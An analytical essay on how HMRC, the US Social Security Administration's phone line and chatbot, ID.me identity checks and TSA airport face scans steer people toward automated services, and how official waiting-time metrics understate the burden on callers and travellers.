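A joint study by the Chartered Institute of Taxation and the accountants' body ICAEW found that more than a third of contact attempts were to chase an earlier enquiry. At that rate, every two new enquiries lead to at least one chasing contact, which adds 50 per cent to the workload. However, the study was about tax agents (ICAEW, *HMRC accused of damaging trust in the tax system*, 2025), and agents have many cases to chase. HMRC estimates that at least 13 per cent of all calls chase progress, which would add about 15 per cent.

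Chasing is part of what managers call failure demand, which is contact caused by an organisation failing to do something or doing it wrong. HMRC put 72 per cent of its 2023-24 calls in this category, up from 65 per cent in 2018-19. The figure overstates HMRC's share of the blame because it includes calls caused by customers' errors and calls made before HMRC's deadline for a reply had passed.

HMRC also estimated that 66 per cent of calls could have been dealt with online. If both estimates cover the same calls, at least 38 per cent of calls fall into both groups. For example, a caller might be able to check on a late refund in an app, but would not have needed to check if HMRC had paid it on time.

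Advisers answered 22 per cent fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20, but each call took 21 per cent longer on average, so the total time spent on calls fell by only about 6 per cent (0.78 × 1.21 = 0.94). Simple queries moving online may account for some of the extra time per call, but the National Audit Office thought that advisers might also have become less efficient, or that callers who struggled to get through might have been saving up several questions for one call.

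### HMRC's reply

HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, called the committee's claims "completely baseless". In a letter, he said HMRC had always used its resources to get the best performance across all its services. He blamed the decline on tight budgets and a growing number of taxpayers with more complex needs (Markson, 2025, *PAC chair defends criticism of HMRC’s customer service approach*). He also pointed out that waits had fallen by 17 minutes since the previous April and that more than 80 per cent of customers were satisfied with the digital services.

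Two months earlier, HMRC had denied any bad intent at a Public Accounts Committee hearing (*Oral evidence*, 2024). Myrtle Lloyd, its head of customer services, said "We do not deliberately degrade" the service. She explained that HMRC cut callers off at 70 minutes because very long queues slowed the phone system. Harra gave a "categoric assurance" that the cut-off was not meant to push people online. He argued that moving simple queries to the website freed advisers to help vulnerable people and those with complicated affairs, who would otherwise wait behind callers with easy questions.

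That argument makes sense for callers who only want to reset a password or look up a tax code or National Insurance number. HMRC received more than three million such calls in 2023-24, about 8 per cent of the total. The 66 per cent figure does not account for whether the caller could use the online service. HMRC estimates that up to seven million people may need help to do so.

Growth in the number of taxpayers explains little of the decline. HMRC estimated that this growth added only 1.9 per cent to calls and letters over two years, and that frozen tax thresholds added 1.1 per cent in 2023-24. It had no estimate for the effect of complexity, which may have been larger. The satisfaction figure comes from a survey that about 5 per cent of users answer, and people who do simple tasks online would probably be happier than those with hard problems in any case.

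The average wait fell by 17 minutes, from about 28 in March 2024 to 11 that October, but this compares one of the worst months with a good one. The average for 2024-25 as a whole was 19 minutes, only four fewer than the year before, according to ICAEW. HMRC had told the committee that it expected to keep answering 85 per cent of attempts for the rest of that year, but it answered 75.2 per cent between January and March 2025.

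The service later improved. ICAEW reported that in 2025-26 HMRC answered 85.1 per cent of attempts and met its annual phone target for the first time since 2017-18, but missed its other five headline targets. The average wait was still over 12 minutes, according to Tax Adviser's *Technical Newsdesk* (2026). Neither figure measures how many people the recorded messages turned away.

The gains were also uneven across phone lines. Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026) includes a Treasury minister's figures for each line's average speed of answer, which counts only time in the queue. Between 2023-24 and the first eight months of 2025-26, this wait fell from 37 minutes to 17 on the Self Assessment line but rose from 22 to 27 on the line for employers.

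### Deliberate or underfunded?

HMRC closed helplines on purpose. The dispute is over whether it wanted long waits on the lines that stayed open or just failed to prevent them.

The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, inferred intent from three of the auditors' findings: HMRC had increasingly restricted the supply of phone services, had begun ending calls after deflection messages, and had closed or limited four helplines. These findings show that HMRC chose to let fewer people reach an adviser, but not that it wanted callers who still got through to wait longer. HMRC had expected the closures to shorten other queues.

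HMRC's spending is better evidence of its intentions. In 2023-24 it took £20 million from its modernisation budget to hire temporary staff for phones and post, which it probably would not have done if it wanted its phone lines to fail. In May 2024 the Treasury gave it another £51 million, enough for about 1,500 more staff, and by October HMRC was meeting its target. This suggests that a staff shortage had caused much of the problem. The improvement is weaker evidence of what HMRC wanted, because the Treasury's money was meant for the helplines.

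On the other hand, HMRC forecast in January 2024 that, even if every planned saving worked, it would have 950 fewer staff in 2024-25 than it needed to meet its targets. It expected only 65 to 70 per cent of callers who wanted an adviser to get through. These forecasts mean that someone decided to accept a bad service, but not that anyone wanted one. The evidence therefore fits the committee's 2024 phrase, "conscious choices", better than its 2025 claim that HMRC hoped the failure would force people online.

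Internal papers could show whether HMRC degraded its phone service deliberately. A business case that counted longer waits as a benefit because they would increase use of the website would be evidence that it did. Papers that described long waits only as a result of having too few staff would support HMRC. An agency's failure to make cheap fixes is weaker evidence of intent. For example, HMRC could have warned people before cutting them off, which costs far less than providing an adviser. HMRC said its old phone system prevented it from offering callbacks and live waiting times, which is plausible.

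Perhaps nobody intended the result. The Treasury cut the budget partly because HMRC had promised that callers would move online. HMRC then restricted its phone lines because the budget was too small, and Harra told MPs that it was up to ministers to choose between the options he set out. To break this cycle, the National Audit Office recommended cutting staff only after a digital service had demonstrably reduced the work.

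HMRC's motive doesn't change how long callers wait, but it matters on Nozick's account of coercion, which requires the coercer to aim to change what the other person does. Wertheimer's test depends on what the caller has a right to. This puts HMRC's callers in a weak position, because although HMRC promises in its charter to be responsive, no individual caller can enforce the 85 per cent target.

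The motive also affects the remedy. More money should fix an underfunded phone line, but an agency that wants callers to leave might spend the money elsewhere, so it would need a binding minimum standard. The committee proposed a target for waiting times and an automatic response whenever service fell more than five percentage points below target, neither of which depended on motive. HMRC rejected both, according to *HMRC rejects recommendations to improve customer service performance* (Dunton, 2025). It said that it already monitored waiting times and adjusted staffing without waiting for a trigger. It agreed to provide callbacks, accurate waiting times and warnings before cut-offs once it had a new phone system in 2026-27.

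### The next round of savings

HMRC has hired Capgemini, NiCE and Route 101 to build that system, which will have more AI and self-service, according to ITPro's *HMRC continues digital transformation drive with Capgemini AI deal*. City AM's *Labour to give HMRC £500m for AI boost* reported that the government has also set aside £500 million for an AI assistant called "Ask HMRC", partly to reduce the resources used to answer phones.

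Taxpayers can already ask questions on GOV.UK Chat, the government's general AI chatbot. The government cites research suggesting that it could answer up to half of callers' questions. ICAEW warned that the chatbot may not suit complex cases, because it draws on HMRC's published guidance but not on its more detailed manuals. The government has promised to keep helplines for "those that need it", but the promise does not specify who decides whether a caller needs one, a decision HMRC has until now sometimes made with a recorded message.

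Digital and automated channels handled 78 per cent of customer interactions in 2025-26, and HMRC wants at least 90 per cent by 2029-30. It is also under more pressure to save money than before, and must find £886 million in efficiencies by 2028-29. That is about 15 per cent of its planned spending, a larger share than any other department must find, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026). In ICAEW's *Agents continue to report low resolution rates when contacting HMRC* (2026), the two professional bodies acknowledged that HMRC's staff had become easier to reach, but said too many issues remained unresolved.

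## The US Social Security phone line and its chatbot

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to about 75 million people. Its national 800 number received about 94 million calls in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). An AI chatbot now answers calls first. The answer rate at HMRC excluded callers whom HMRC's recordings had turned away. SSA's main measure of waiting time also excludes people who never got through, and it counts most of those who did as having a wait of zero.

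Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, doubted the wait times that SSA was publishing, and its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, agreed to an independent review. SSA's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, conducted the audit and reported it in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

### The path of a call

The bot first asks callers how it can help. At the time of the audit it could answer 74 common questions, and the automated system could also do a few routine jobs, such as ordering a replacement Medicare card. Callers who want a person have to ask for one during office hours, which they can do by saying "agent", and then join a queue. If the estimated wait is more than five minutes, the system tells them the estimate and offers a callback, which lets them hang up and keep their place. If the queues are full, the system tells callers to try later and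 ends the call.

| How calls ended in fiscal 2025 | Calls, in millions | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system handled the call | 34.7 | 37% |
| Employee answered after the caller held | 9.3 | 10% |
| Employee rang the caller back | 23.8 | 25% |
| Caller got no service | about 25 | 27% |

The order of these steps affects how the friction works. The woman ringing the benefits office heard about the fifty-minute wait before she chose the bot, whereas a caller to SSA reaches the bot first and hears a wait estimate only after asking for a person. A long queue can still push SSA callers towards the bot if they expect one, perhaps because they waited two hours last month. Otherwise, the first obstacle they face is the bot.

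Some callers have struggled to get past the chatbot. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call by John McGing, a former SSA employee, who asked how to prevent overpayments to his son that the agency might later claim back. The bot kept giving him general answers, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only when the bot malfunctioned.

AARP, an organisation for older Americans, called the line about 25 times in 2025. According to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, the bot could not answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and it sometimes confused retirement benefits with SSI, which is only for people on low incomes. When a tester asked how to estimate her benefit, it recommended the website. When she asked again, it repeated this and added that she could say "agent" if she was unable to apply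 online.

A lawyer at a legal-aid group in Philadelphia told AARP that the bot had cut off some of her clients because it had classified their questions as answered. She also said it had improved dramatically since its launch in April 2025. Marcela Escobar-Alava, SSA's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team had worked on a similar bot but wanted to clean up its policy information before releasing it.

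These accounts can't show how often the bot failed, since people who had a bad experience are more likely to talk to a reporter. But they illustrate why the number of calls a bot handles is a poor measure of how many people it helped. A caller the bot cuts off after a wrong answer may look the same in the logs as one who got what she wanted.

### More automation and fewer staff

The Inspector General's auditors reported that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. The true increase was probably much smaller. SSA explains in a footnote to its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* that until April 2025 it counted automated responses rather than calls, so someone who asked about a lost card and then about the nearest office could be counted twice.

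Figures that the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Collins in 2026 help show how much this mattered. They include 24.7 million automated contacts in the seven months to April 2025, or 3.5 million a month. That leaves 10 million for the other five months of the fiscal year, after the agency corrected its method, or 2 million a month. Some of the drop was real, because a new law on public workers' pensions had brought a rush of calls that winter.

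The starting figure is doubtful too. The same table gives 6.7 million automated contacts for the first seven months of fiscal 2024, which is almost a million a month rather than 300,000. Neither document explains the difference. By the table's figures, automated contacts roughly doubled, from 6.7 million in those seven months to 13.2 million in the same months of fiscal 2026, whereas the audit reports a tenfold rise.

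Meanwhile, the number of SSA employees available to answer the 800 number fell 13 per cent, from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees to the phones each day, and the published average wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. By June 2026 the number of reassigned employees had reached about 2,500, according to Government Executive's *Bisignano deflects customer service questions in congressional testimony* (2026).

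These employees may have answered calls faster without solving as many problems. At a hearing that month, Representative Don Beyer said new phone staff used to get months of training, while the reassigned employees got three hours. They were not doing their usual jobs on the days they answered phones, and the auditors did not examine how that affected the field offices. In *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, Romig and O'Connor (2026) argue that the agency improved its phone service in ways that harmed its other work. They report that in August 2025, most people who wanted to claim retirement or survivor benefits could not get an appointment within a month.

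People who call a local office instead of the 800 number have become less likely to speak to a staff member. Between October and April of fiscal 2024, staff answered 44 per cent of these calls. Two years later they answered 37 per cent, and an automated system introduced since then handled another 18 per cent.

Across the 800 number and the local offices combined, though, employees served more callers, rising from 31.0 million in those seven months of fiscal 2024 to 34.7 million two years later. The number of calls received fell slightly over the same period, and the share that reached a person rose from 38 to 43 per cent. The agency doesn't seem to have withdrawn people from its phones to force callers onto a bot, although it came close to that in the first half of 2025, when it launched the bot while its phone staff were shrinking.

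### How a two-hour wait becomes zero

SSA judges its phone line mainly by average speed of answer. This measures the time from when a caller asks for a person until an employee picks up or the caller accepts a callback. Someone who accepts the first callback offer therefore counts as waiting zero minutes, even if SSA calls back two hours later.

In fiscal 2025, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, callers who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average and those who chose a callback waited 111. There were 9.3 million callers in the first group and 23.8 million in the second, so the average for all 33.1 million depends heavily on how callbacks count:

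- With callbacks as zero: (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 = 17 minutes
- With the wait for the callback: (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 111) / 33.1 = 96 minutes

The first result is close to the published average, which the auditors put at 15 minutes and Nextgov at 15.9. The difference is probably because 59 minutes is an average of monthly figures that isn't weighted by the number of callers each month. The auditors also give a slightly shorter average callback wait, 108.6 minutes, which would lower the second result to 95.

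Ninety-six minutes overstates the burden, because waiting for a callback is usually less burdensome than holding. The caller can cook or do some work, but she has to keep her phone nearby, and the agency doesn't tell her when the callback will come. If a minute of waiting for a callback is w times as burdensome as a minute on hold, the average burden is about 17 + 80w minutes. Setting w = 0 gives SSA's measure, and w = 1 gives the full 96 minutes. If a callback minute is a quarter as burdensome as a hold minute, the average burden is about 37 minutes.

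Nobody has measured w, and it must vary widely. It might be close to zero for a retired person at home, but a warehouse worker who can't take personal calls during a shift could miss the callback. Publishing the two waits separately, with the number of people in each group, would be more informative.

The audit gives both waits for each month but no average for the two groups together, though one can be estimated. If the average speed of answer counts callbacks as zero, dividing it by the average hold gives the share of callers who held. In September 2025 that share was 7 / 19, or 37 per cent. The other 63 per cent waited an average of 62 minutes for a callback, so the average wait for everyone was about 46 minutes.

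| Minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Average wait on hold | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |
| Estimated average for both groups | 95 | 137 | 46 |

*Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (Kornfield and Rein, 2026), a Washington Post article, reported that a draft of the audit included a "total wait time" that averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. This fits the estimates in the table. According to the draft's revision history, the figure disappeared after SSA reviewed the document. Neither the agency nor the Inspector General's office answered the Post's questions about it. Kornfield and Rein also reported that the acting inspector general met Bisignano regularly and gave him information about her work.

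Service improved on both measures between January and September 2025. The published wait fell by 76 per cent, and the estimated average wait across callers who held and those who took callbacks fell by 66 per cent. But the published measure can fall even when nobody's wait gets shorter, because it counts callbacks as zero wait. If 100 callers each face an hour's wait, and 30 hold while 70 take callbacks, the average speed of answer is 18 minutes. If 20 of those on hold switch to callbacks, it drops to six minutes, although all 100 still wait an hour to speak to someone.

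SSA's own performance report includes a less flattering measure, a "service level" of 13.9 per cent for waits under ten minutes in fiscal 2025. The report doesn't define this measure in detail, but the measure can't count callbacks as instant answers, because callbacks made up more than 70 per cent of the calls that employees handled.

Government Executive reported that Bisignano introduced the rule counting callbacks as zero wait in the summer of 2025, but the audit suggests that the rule is older. In October 2024, callers waited 51 minutes on hold or 109 for a callback, and the published average of 13 minutes is possible only if callbacks already counted as zero. Romig and O'Connor say SSA first offered callbacks in 2024, so part of the fall in reported waits since early fiscal 2024, the agency's preferred baseline, may come from callers switching from holds, which count towards the average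 wait, to callbacks, which count as zero.

### Calls that ended without service

The average speed of answer also leaves out the roughly 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 that ended without service. About three million of these calls got a busy message. In March 2025, the worst month, 29 per cent of people who tried to reach an employee succeeded.

SSA classes most of the rest, 21.3 million, as "abandoned in queue", a category that covers three different events. Some callers hung up while on hold. Others missed their callback after the system tried them three times. The third group was promised a callback that no employee made by the end of the day. SSA cancels these requests overnight, so the caller has to start again. It counts these calls as abandoned even though the agency failed to call back and the caller did not choose to give up. The auditors did not say how many calls fell into each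 group.

Callers waited between 22 and 38 minutes, depending on the month, before they abandoned a call. Even at 22 minutes each, the 21.3 million abandoned calls add up to 7.8 million hours of waiting, none of which counted toward the published average. Leaving out these calls also makes the average look better when people give up. A caller who would have got through after 90 minutes raises the average if she stays on the line, but doesn't affect it if she hangs up after 40.

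The number of people who went without help is harder to know, because someone who fails four times and gets through on the fifth adds four unserved calls and one served call to the total. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, repeatedly called her local office and the 800 number after her payments stopped when she closed a bank account. She told AARP that she asked for a callback and never got one. The nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away, and a senator's staff eventually fixed the problem.

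Warren's staff called the line every hour between 12 and 20 June 2025 to measure the problem themselves. The Social Security War Room, a group of Senate Democrats, reported that more than half of the 50 or so calls never reached a human, and that callers waited 102 minutes on average on the rest. The sample was small, and the people who collected it were looking for evidence against the agency. The auditors' figure for callers who held that month was lower, at 64.5 minutes, but still almost five times the published 13.3 minutes.

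### The agency's case

SSA answers its critics largely by citing the audit. In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the agency pointed out that the auditors had found its published figures accurate and its service improved, and that it had served 65 per cent more callers than the year before. The auditors credited both a new phone platform and the reassigned staff. The old platform began giving busy messages at about 12,000 calls, while some queues on the new one could hold 40,000.

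"Accurate" here means that the auditors recalculated SSA's figures using its own definitions and got the same results. The average speed of answer is not how long people wait, though the agency's press release called it the "average wait time". The 65 per cent figure is also inflated, because it includes the double-counted automated calls. In the seven months to April 2025, employees served only 7 per cent more callers on the 800 number than a year earlier.

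SSA reported more impressive figures in October 2026, with an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, better than its target of six, and no busy messages for six months. Call routing and automated voice service had handled 40 per cent of calls, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). For July 2026 alone, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average of 0.6 minutes.

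The zero-wait rule is unlikely to explain an average as low as 0.6 minutes. If people on hold still waited 19 minutes, as they did in September 2025, 97 per cent of callers would have had to take callbacks to produce that average. Romig and O'Connor put the actual share at about three-quarters. Unless that share has risen sharply, people on hold must be waiting far less than they used to.

How long callbacks take is less certain. At the June 2026 hearing, Bisignano confirmed that callbacks are counted as zero wait time and said they generally came within 30 minutes, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. That would be half the September 2025 wait. News From The States reported that he also said the agency was answering 90 per cent of calls, while SSA's table gives 75 per cent for October to April. Both figures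 could be true if the rate rose in the spring.

The December audit covered the period up to September 2025, so it did not test any of these figures. The Inspector General's next semiannual report to Congress, in spring 2026, noted measurable progress in phone service, according to ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026). Critics quoted in the article argued that temporary staff transfers had produced some of the gains and moved the bottleneck elsewhere.

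SSA could settle the question of callbacks by publishing how long they take, as it did in the spring of 2025. That July, it removed the figure from its website along with most other phone measures. A spokesman told USA Today (2025) that the new measures would reflect people's "real-life experiences" and highlight the fastest ways to get service. Bisignano told lawmakers that the waiting times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling.

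Published waiting times help people decide when to ring, although he may be right that a long one deters some people who need help. KION reported that when CNN tested the line in the summer of 2025, the stated wait was three minutes just after it opened at 8am and between 40 and 90 minutes at other times. A caller who knew this could save an hour by ringing early. A caller who saw only the published July average of 7.5 minutes would think the time of day made little difference.

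### Did callers choose the bot or give up on a person?

The available figures don't show how many callers who used only the automated system were happy to do so. Callers who speak to an employee can take a survey afterwards, and 87 per cent of those who answered the question in fiscal 2025 said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who dealt only with the automated system didn't get this survey. SSA collects their feedback through its website, along with feedback on every other kind of service. This method is likely to miss people who call because they can't use the website.

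Between October 2025 and April 2026, automation accounted for 37 per cent of the callers served on the 800 number, and the average speed of answer was 8.4 minutes. For the full year, SSA reported 40 per cent and 5.6 minutes. This is weak evidence that long queues were not the main reason people used the bot. If they were, its share should have fallen as the queues got shorter. But the two percentages may not be comparable, because the second includes call routing. The bot may also have become more useful, or harder to get past.

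SSA probably already has the records to distinguish between those two explanations, since it reviews transcripts of callers' conversations with the bot. The transcripts should show how many times a caller asked for a person and whether the caller or the bot ended the call. If most people who finish with the bot never ask for a person, that supports the agency's view that they are choosing a quicker service. If many ask two or three times and then hang up, the agency is counting people who gave up as people it served. SSA currently lists better "call containment", meaning that more calls end without reaching a person, as an achievement.

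The agency would also need to know what callers did next. Someone who calls again two days later with the same question, or goes to a field office, probably didn't get what she needed from the bot. A caller who does neither may have been satisfied or may have given up, like the people who stopped applying for disability benefits when their local offices closed. For some requests, SSA could check the result directly in its records, which should show whether it sent a replacement Medicare card to a caller who asked for one, or whether a caller who asked about survivor benefits later claimed them.

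A small trial would give the clearest answer. SSA could offer a random sample of callers a choice between the bot and an employee, with no wait for either, and compare them with callers who go through the usual process. Suppose 60 in 100 callers normally finish with the bot, but only 45 do when they can speak to a person immediately. Then 15 of the 60 were using the bot because a person was harder to reach. The trial should also record how many callers in each group got no help at all, because some who would choose an employee may normally hang up without using either.

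## Face recognition with a slower alternative

People who dislike Social Security's chatbot can ask for a person, but anyone rejected by a face-recognition check has to find one, however long it takes. Many people who claimed unemployment benefits during the Covid-19 pandemic were in that position after their states hired a company called ID.me to check identities. At US airport security checkpoints, the face scan rarely fails, but passengers can refuse it and have an officer check their ID instead. Being checked by a person is free in both cases, so any pressure to use face recognition comes from the time the alternative takes, or the time people expect it to take.

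### How ID.me checked identities

ID.me had contracts worth nearly $45 million with at least 25 state agencies. ID.me (2022) described the check in a letter to Congress. A claimant uploaded a photo of her driving licence or passport and took a selfie. Face-recognition software compared the two pictures, and the company looked for her details in financial and phone records. If everything matched, the process took minutes. If not, the system sent her to a video call with an ID.me employee, known as a Trusted Referee. She had to upload identity documents before the call and show them on camera.

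Some people failed the check because they had recently changed their name, lived abroad or had no credit history, not because the software had misread their face. ID.me pointed out that older methods had excluded such people too, because many agencies asked questions based on credit records, which an estimated 26 million Americans didn't have. Fraudsters could easily find the answers to these questions. Under ID.me's rules, only a referee, not the software, could refuse someone.

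According to ID.me, 85 to 90 per cent of people who verified their identity used the automated route, and the rest needed a video call. These figures leave out everyone who gave up. Suppose 100 claimants start, 60 pass with a selfie, 10 pass on a video call and 30 drop out. ID.me would report that 86 per cent (60 of 70) used the automated route, although only 60 per cent of those who started passed that way. The Colorado Sun (May 2021) warned claimants that the process had nine steps and that many people stopped after the selfie, which was step six.

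### Hours in a video queue

Two House committees investigated ID.me in 2022 and published their findings that November in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022). In April 2021, the average wait for a video call was four hours or more in 14 of 21 states. The committees also released the company's monthly records, *Average Wait Time (in Minutes) for Users Entering ID.me’s Supervised Remote Pathway*, which include these five states:

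| Average wait, in minutes | January 2021 | April 2021 | July 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 252 | 281 | 3 | 120 |
| Pennsylvania | 137 | 240 | 4 | 89 |
| North Dakota | 174 | 575 | 3 | 89 |
| New Jersey | – | 6 | 3 | 95 |
| Mississippi | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |

ID.me measured the wait from when a claimant had uploaded all her documents until a referee answered. As at Social Security, the average leaves out anyone who left the queue before getting an answer. Social Security's callers could hang up and wait for a callback, but ID.me offered no callbacks. It had also removed the option to book an appointment because bookings were "hindering efficiency", according to documents the committees obtained. The lack of both was hardest on people who shared a phone or used a library computer. In 2021 about 15 per cent of American adults had no smartphone and 23 per cent had no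 computer.

The committees recommended offering an in-person check as well. They cited New Jersey, which had hired another company to provide one, and described its average wait of six minutes in April 2021 as much shorter than any other state's. But according to ID.me's records, Mississippi averaged one minute that month, and by January 2022 New Jersey's wait was slightly longer than Pennsylvania's. ID.me's own in-person service in New Jersey began in November 2021, according to its letter. If the committees meant that service, it cannot explain a short wait seven months earlier. The records for New Jersey and Mississippi both begin in March 2021, so the two states may have had short waits because few people were in the queue. An in-person check would still have helped people without a phone or computer, even if it didn't shorten the wait.

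Most people in the video queue had already tried the automated route, so the wait could not push them towards it. They could only keep waiting, try again later or give up on the benefit.

### ID.me's public account

At the time, ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, blamed the long waits on fraud. He told Denver7 that about half of the backlogged claims were fraudulent, and that the company was hiring 40 to 50 video staff a week. At least one customer, Pennsylvania's labour department, seems not to have known how bad the waits were. A spokeswoman told FOX43 in spring 2021 that the longest wait the department knew of was a few hours, but the average in Pennsylvania that April was four hours.

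The committees also accused ID.me of misleading the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which was considering hiring it. According to the minutes of an April 2021 meeting, the company said its wait was "about 2 hours as of today". This was half the monthly average in most states, but it may have been true that day. In May the average in most states fell to between two and three hours. But the IRS could have learned little from one day's figure about how long the wait could get.

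In response to the committees' findings, ID.me said that the waits had been temporary and that historic levels of fraud had caused them (Insurance Journal, 2022). Its records partly support this, since by July 2021 the average wait was five minutes or less in every state with data. But long waits kept coming back, and California's average was two hours or more in six of the 18 months to March 2022.

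Fraud was a serious problem, but its size is disputed, and a high estimate makes a slow identity check easier to justify. In June 2021 Hall said the country had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims. The committees found no method behind this number. The Labor Department's inspector general had identified $45.7 billion in potential fraud, and put improper payments of all kinds at $163 billion or more. Hall denied using his estimate to benefit his company, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

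An early trial in Florida shows how hard it is to distinguish fraudsters from people who gave up. In July 2020 the state told about 52,000 people with suspicious-looking claims that they could prove their identity through ID.me. About 26 per cent tried, and 86 per cent of those succeeded, or roughly 11,600 people. About 38,500 never tried. Many were probably criminals using stolen names, but if one in ten was a real claimant who missed the message or was put off by the process, the trial lost about 3,850 people, a third as many as it helped. Florida could have checked how many were real claimants by contacting a sample of those who hadn't responded.

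Agencies paid ID.me only when someone verified their identity or logged in. The company said this gave it the same interests as the agencies. It had a reason to stop people giving up, but it earned no more from a claimant who got through in five minutes than from one who waited five hours.

### The IRS changes course

The IRS used ID.me in 2021 for advance payments of the Child Tax Credit. In early 2022 the IRS announced it would stop using the service, after public criticism of its face recognition. The criticism was about privacy and security rather than waiting times, and Gizmodo called the episode a "major privacy backlash".

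The IRS did not drop ID.me at once. In a second letter to Congress in June 2022, ID.me (2022) listed changes it had agreed to make for the agency. It would delete selfies within 24 hours and let taxpayers go to a referee without a face scan. It also agreed to offer this option to people claiming unemployment benefits in California and Oregon.

The video queue was now also open to people who did not want a face scan, but they had to wait. For IRS users, the wait averaged 41 minutes in the first three months of 2022. A three-minute wait, as in July 2021, would have made avoiding the scan almost effortless, but few people with a job or children could have waited the four or five hours it took in April 2021.

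### Refusing a face scan at the airport

At ordinary US airport checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) photographs travellers and uses software to compare each picture with the one on the traveller's ID. A separate scheme for frequent flyers, TSA PreCheck Touchless ID, compares the traveller's face with photos of people due to travel through the airport that day. By May 2025 the TSA was using face recognition at more than 250 airports and planned to expand to over 430.

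Travellers may decline the scan and show their ID to an officer. In SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Rolls Out Facial Recognition at 84 Airports, Raising Privacy Concerns*, TSA promises that this "will not take longer" and that travellers will keep their place in line. *Secure Skies*, from the airline lobby group Airlines for America, repeats the promise about the line. TSA says it normally deletes the images as soon as it has verified the traveller or, for Touchless ID, 24 hours after the scheduled departure.

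*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) summarises a report on the programme published in May 2025 by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The staff recommended that the scans remain voluntary. In tests of the software, West Africans had the highest rate of failed matches, at only 0.21 per cent, or about one in 500 scans. If the software performs as well at checkpoints, far more people reach the human route by refusing the scan than by failing it, unless refusals are extremely rare.

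The board's staff also found only 97 complaints about face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, although TSA receives about 2,000 reports from travellers a day. The low count is weak evidence that travellers were content, because TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition.

### What the travellers' survey can show

*Comply to Fly?* also presents a survey by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harms from AI and wants TSA to halt the scans. It covers 420 responses about flights from March 2024 to early June 2025, at 91 airports:

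- **Notice:** 55.5 per cent saw no sign about the right to opt out, and 74 per cent said they received no clear information about the programme. Only four people said an officer had asked for their consent.
- **People who asked to opt out:** of 237, 195 succeeded and 29 did not. The other 13 were unsure.
- **People who did not ask:** of 174, 83 did not know they could, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance, and 35 felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences. Only eight gave none of these reasons.

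The League recruited respondents through its website, social media, emails and newsletters, as part of a campaign that told people they could refuse. Of the 420 responses, 49 came from Boston, where the League is based. People who follow such a campaign are more likely than other travellers to know their rights, use them and report a bad experience.

This could distort the results a great deal. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 travellers refuse the scan. If one in ten of those who refuse fills in the survey, but only one in 1,000 of the others does, each group will submit about ten responses. Half of the respondents will have refused, although only 1 per cent of travellers did. The survey's 237 requests to opt out are therefore almost useless for estimating how often Americans refuse.

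The bias can understate the problem as well as exaggerate it. Since the campaign told people about the right to refuse, travellers in general may be less likely than the respondents to know about it. Reports of rude officers, however, are more likely to be overrepresented. The survey is better evidence of what can happen at a checkpoint than of how often it happens. For example, some respondents said officers had told them the scan was mandatory, contrary to TSA's policy.

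In the survey, 95 of the 420 respondents (23 per cent) said they had not known they could refuse. Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) gave this share as 74 per cent, but that is the share who received no clear information at the airport.

### Fear of a delay

Buolamwini and colleagues counted 27 respondents who described being slowed down by extra manual screening after they refused, and in one case the delay contributed to a missed flight. At Las Vegas airport in March 2025, one traveller said an officer closed the lane, left her waiting for five minutes and then spent five more studying her documents. The officer suggested that she "consider just allowing the photo next time". Another traveller there that month opted out without trouble.

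TSA's promise that refusing takes no longer is therefore not always true. But 27 people in a self-selected sample can't show the average delay, which might be close to zero.

Even then, fear of a delay could stop people refusing. HuffPost's *Why You Can (And Should) Opt Out Of TSA Facial Recognition* reports that Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator who opposes the scans, said he was told refusing would cause a significant delay. By his account, he refused anyway and there was no apparent delay. A traveller with a flight to catch might have believed the warning and accepted the scan.

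Suppose a traveller would pay $10 to avoid the scan, but thinks refusing carries a 5 per cent chance of missing a $400 flight. The expected loss is $20, so she accepts the scan, even if the true chance is zero. An auditor who timed both routes would find no difference in effort, although she chose the scan because she believed there was one. The prospect of an argument in front of a queue adds a psychological burden that timing would not measure either.

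Timing only the people who refuse the scan could also make the human route look faster than it would be for everyone else. Travellers running late have the most reason to accept the scan, so those who refuse will tend to have time to spare and may be travelling at quieter hours.

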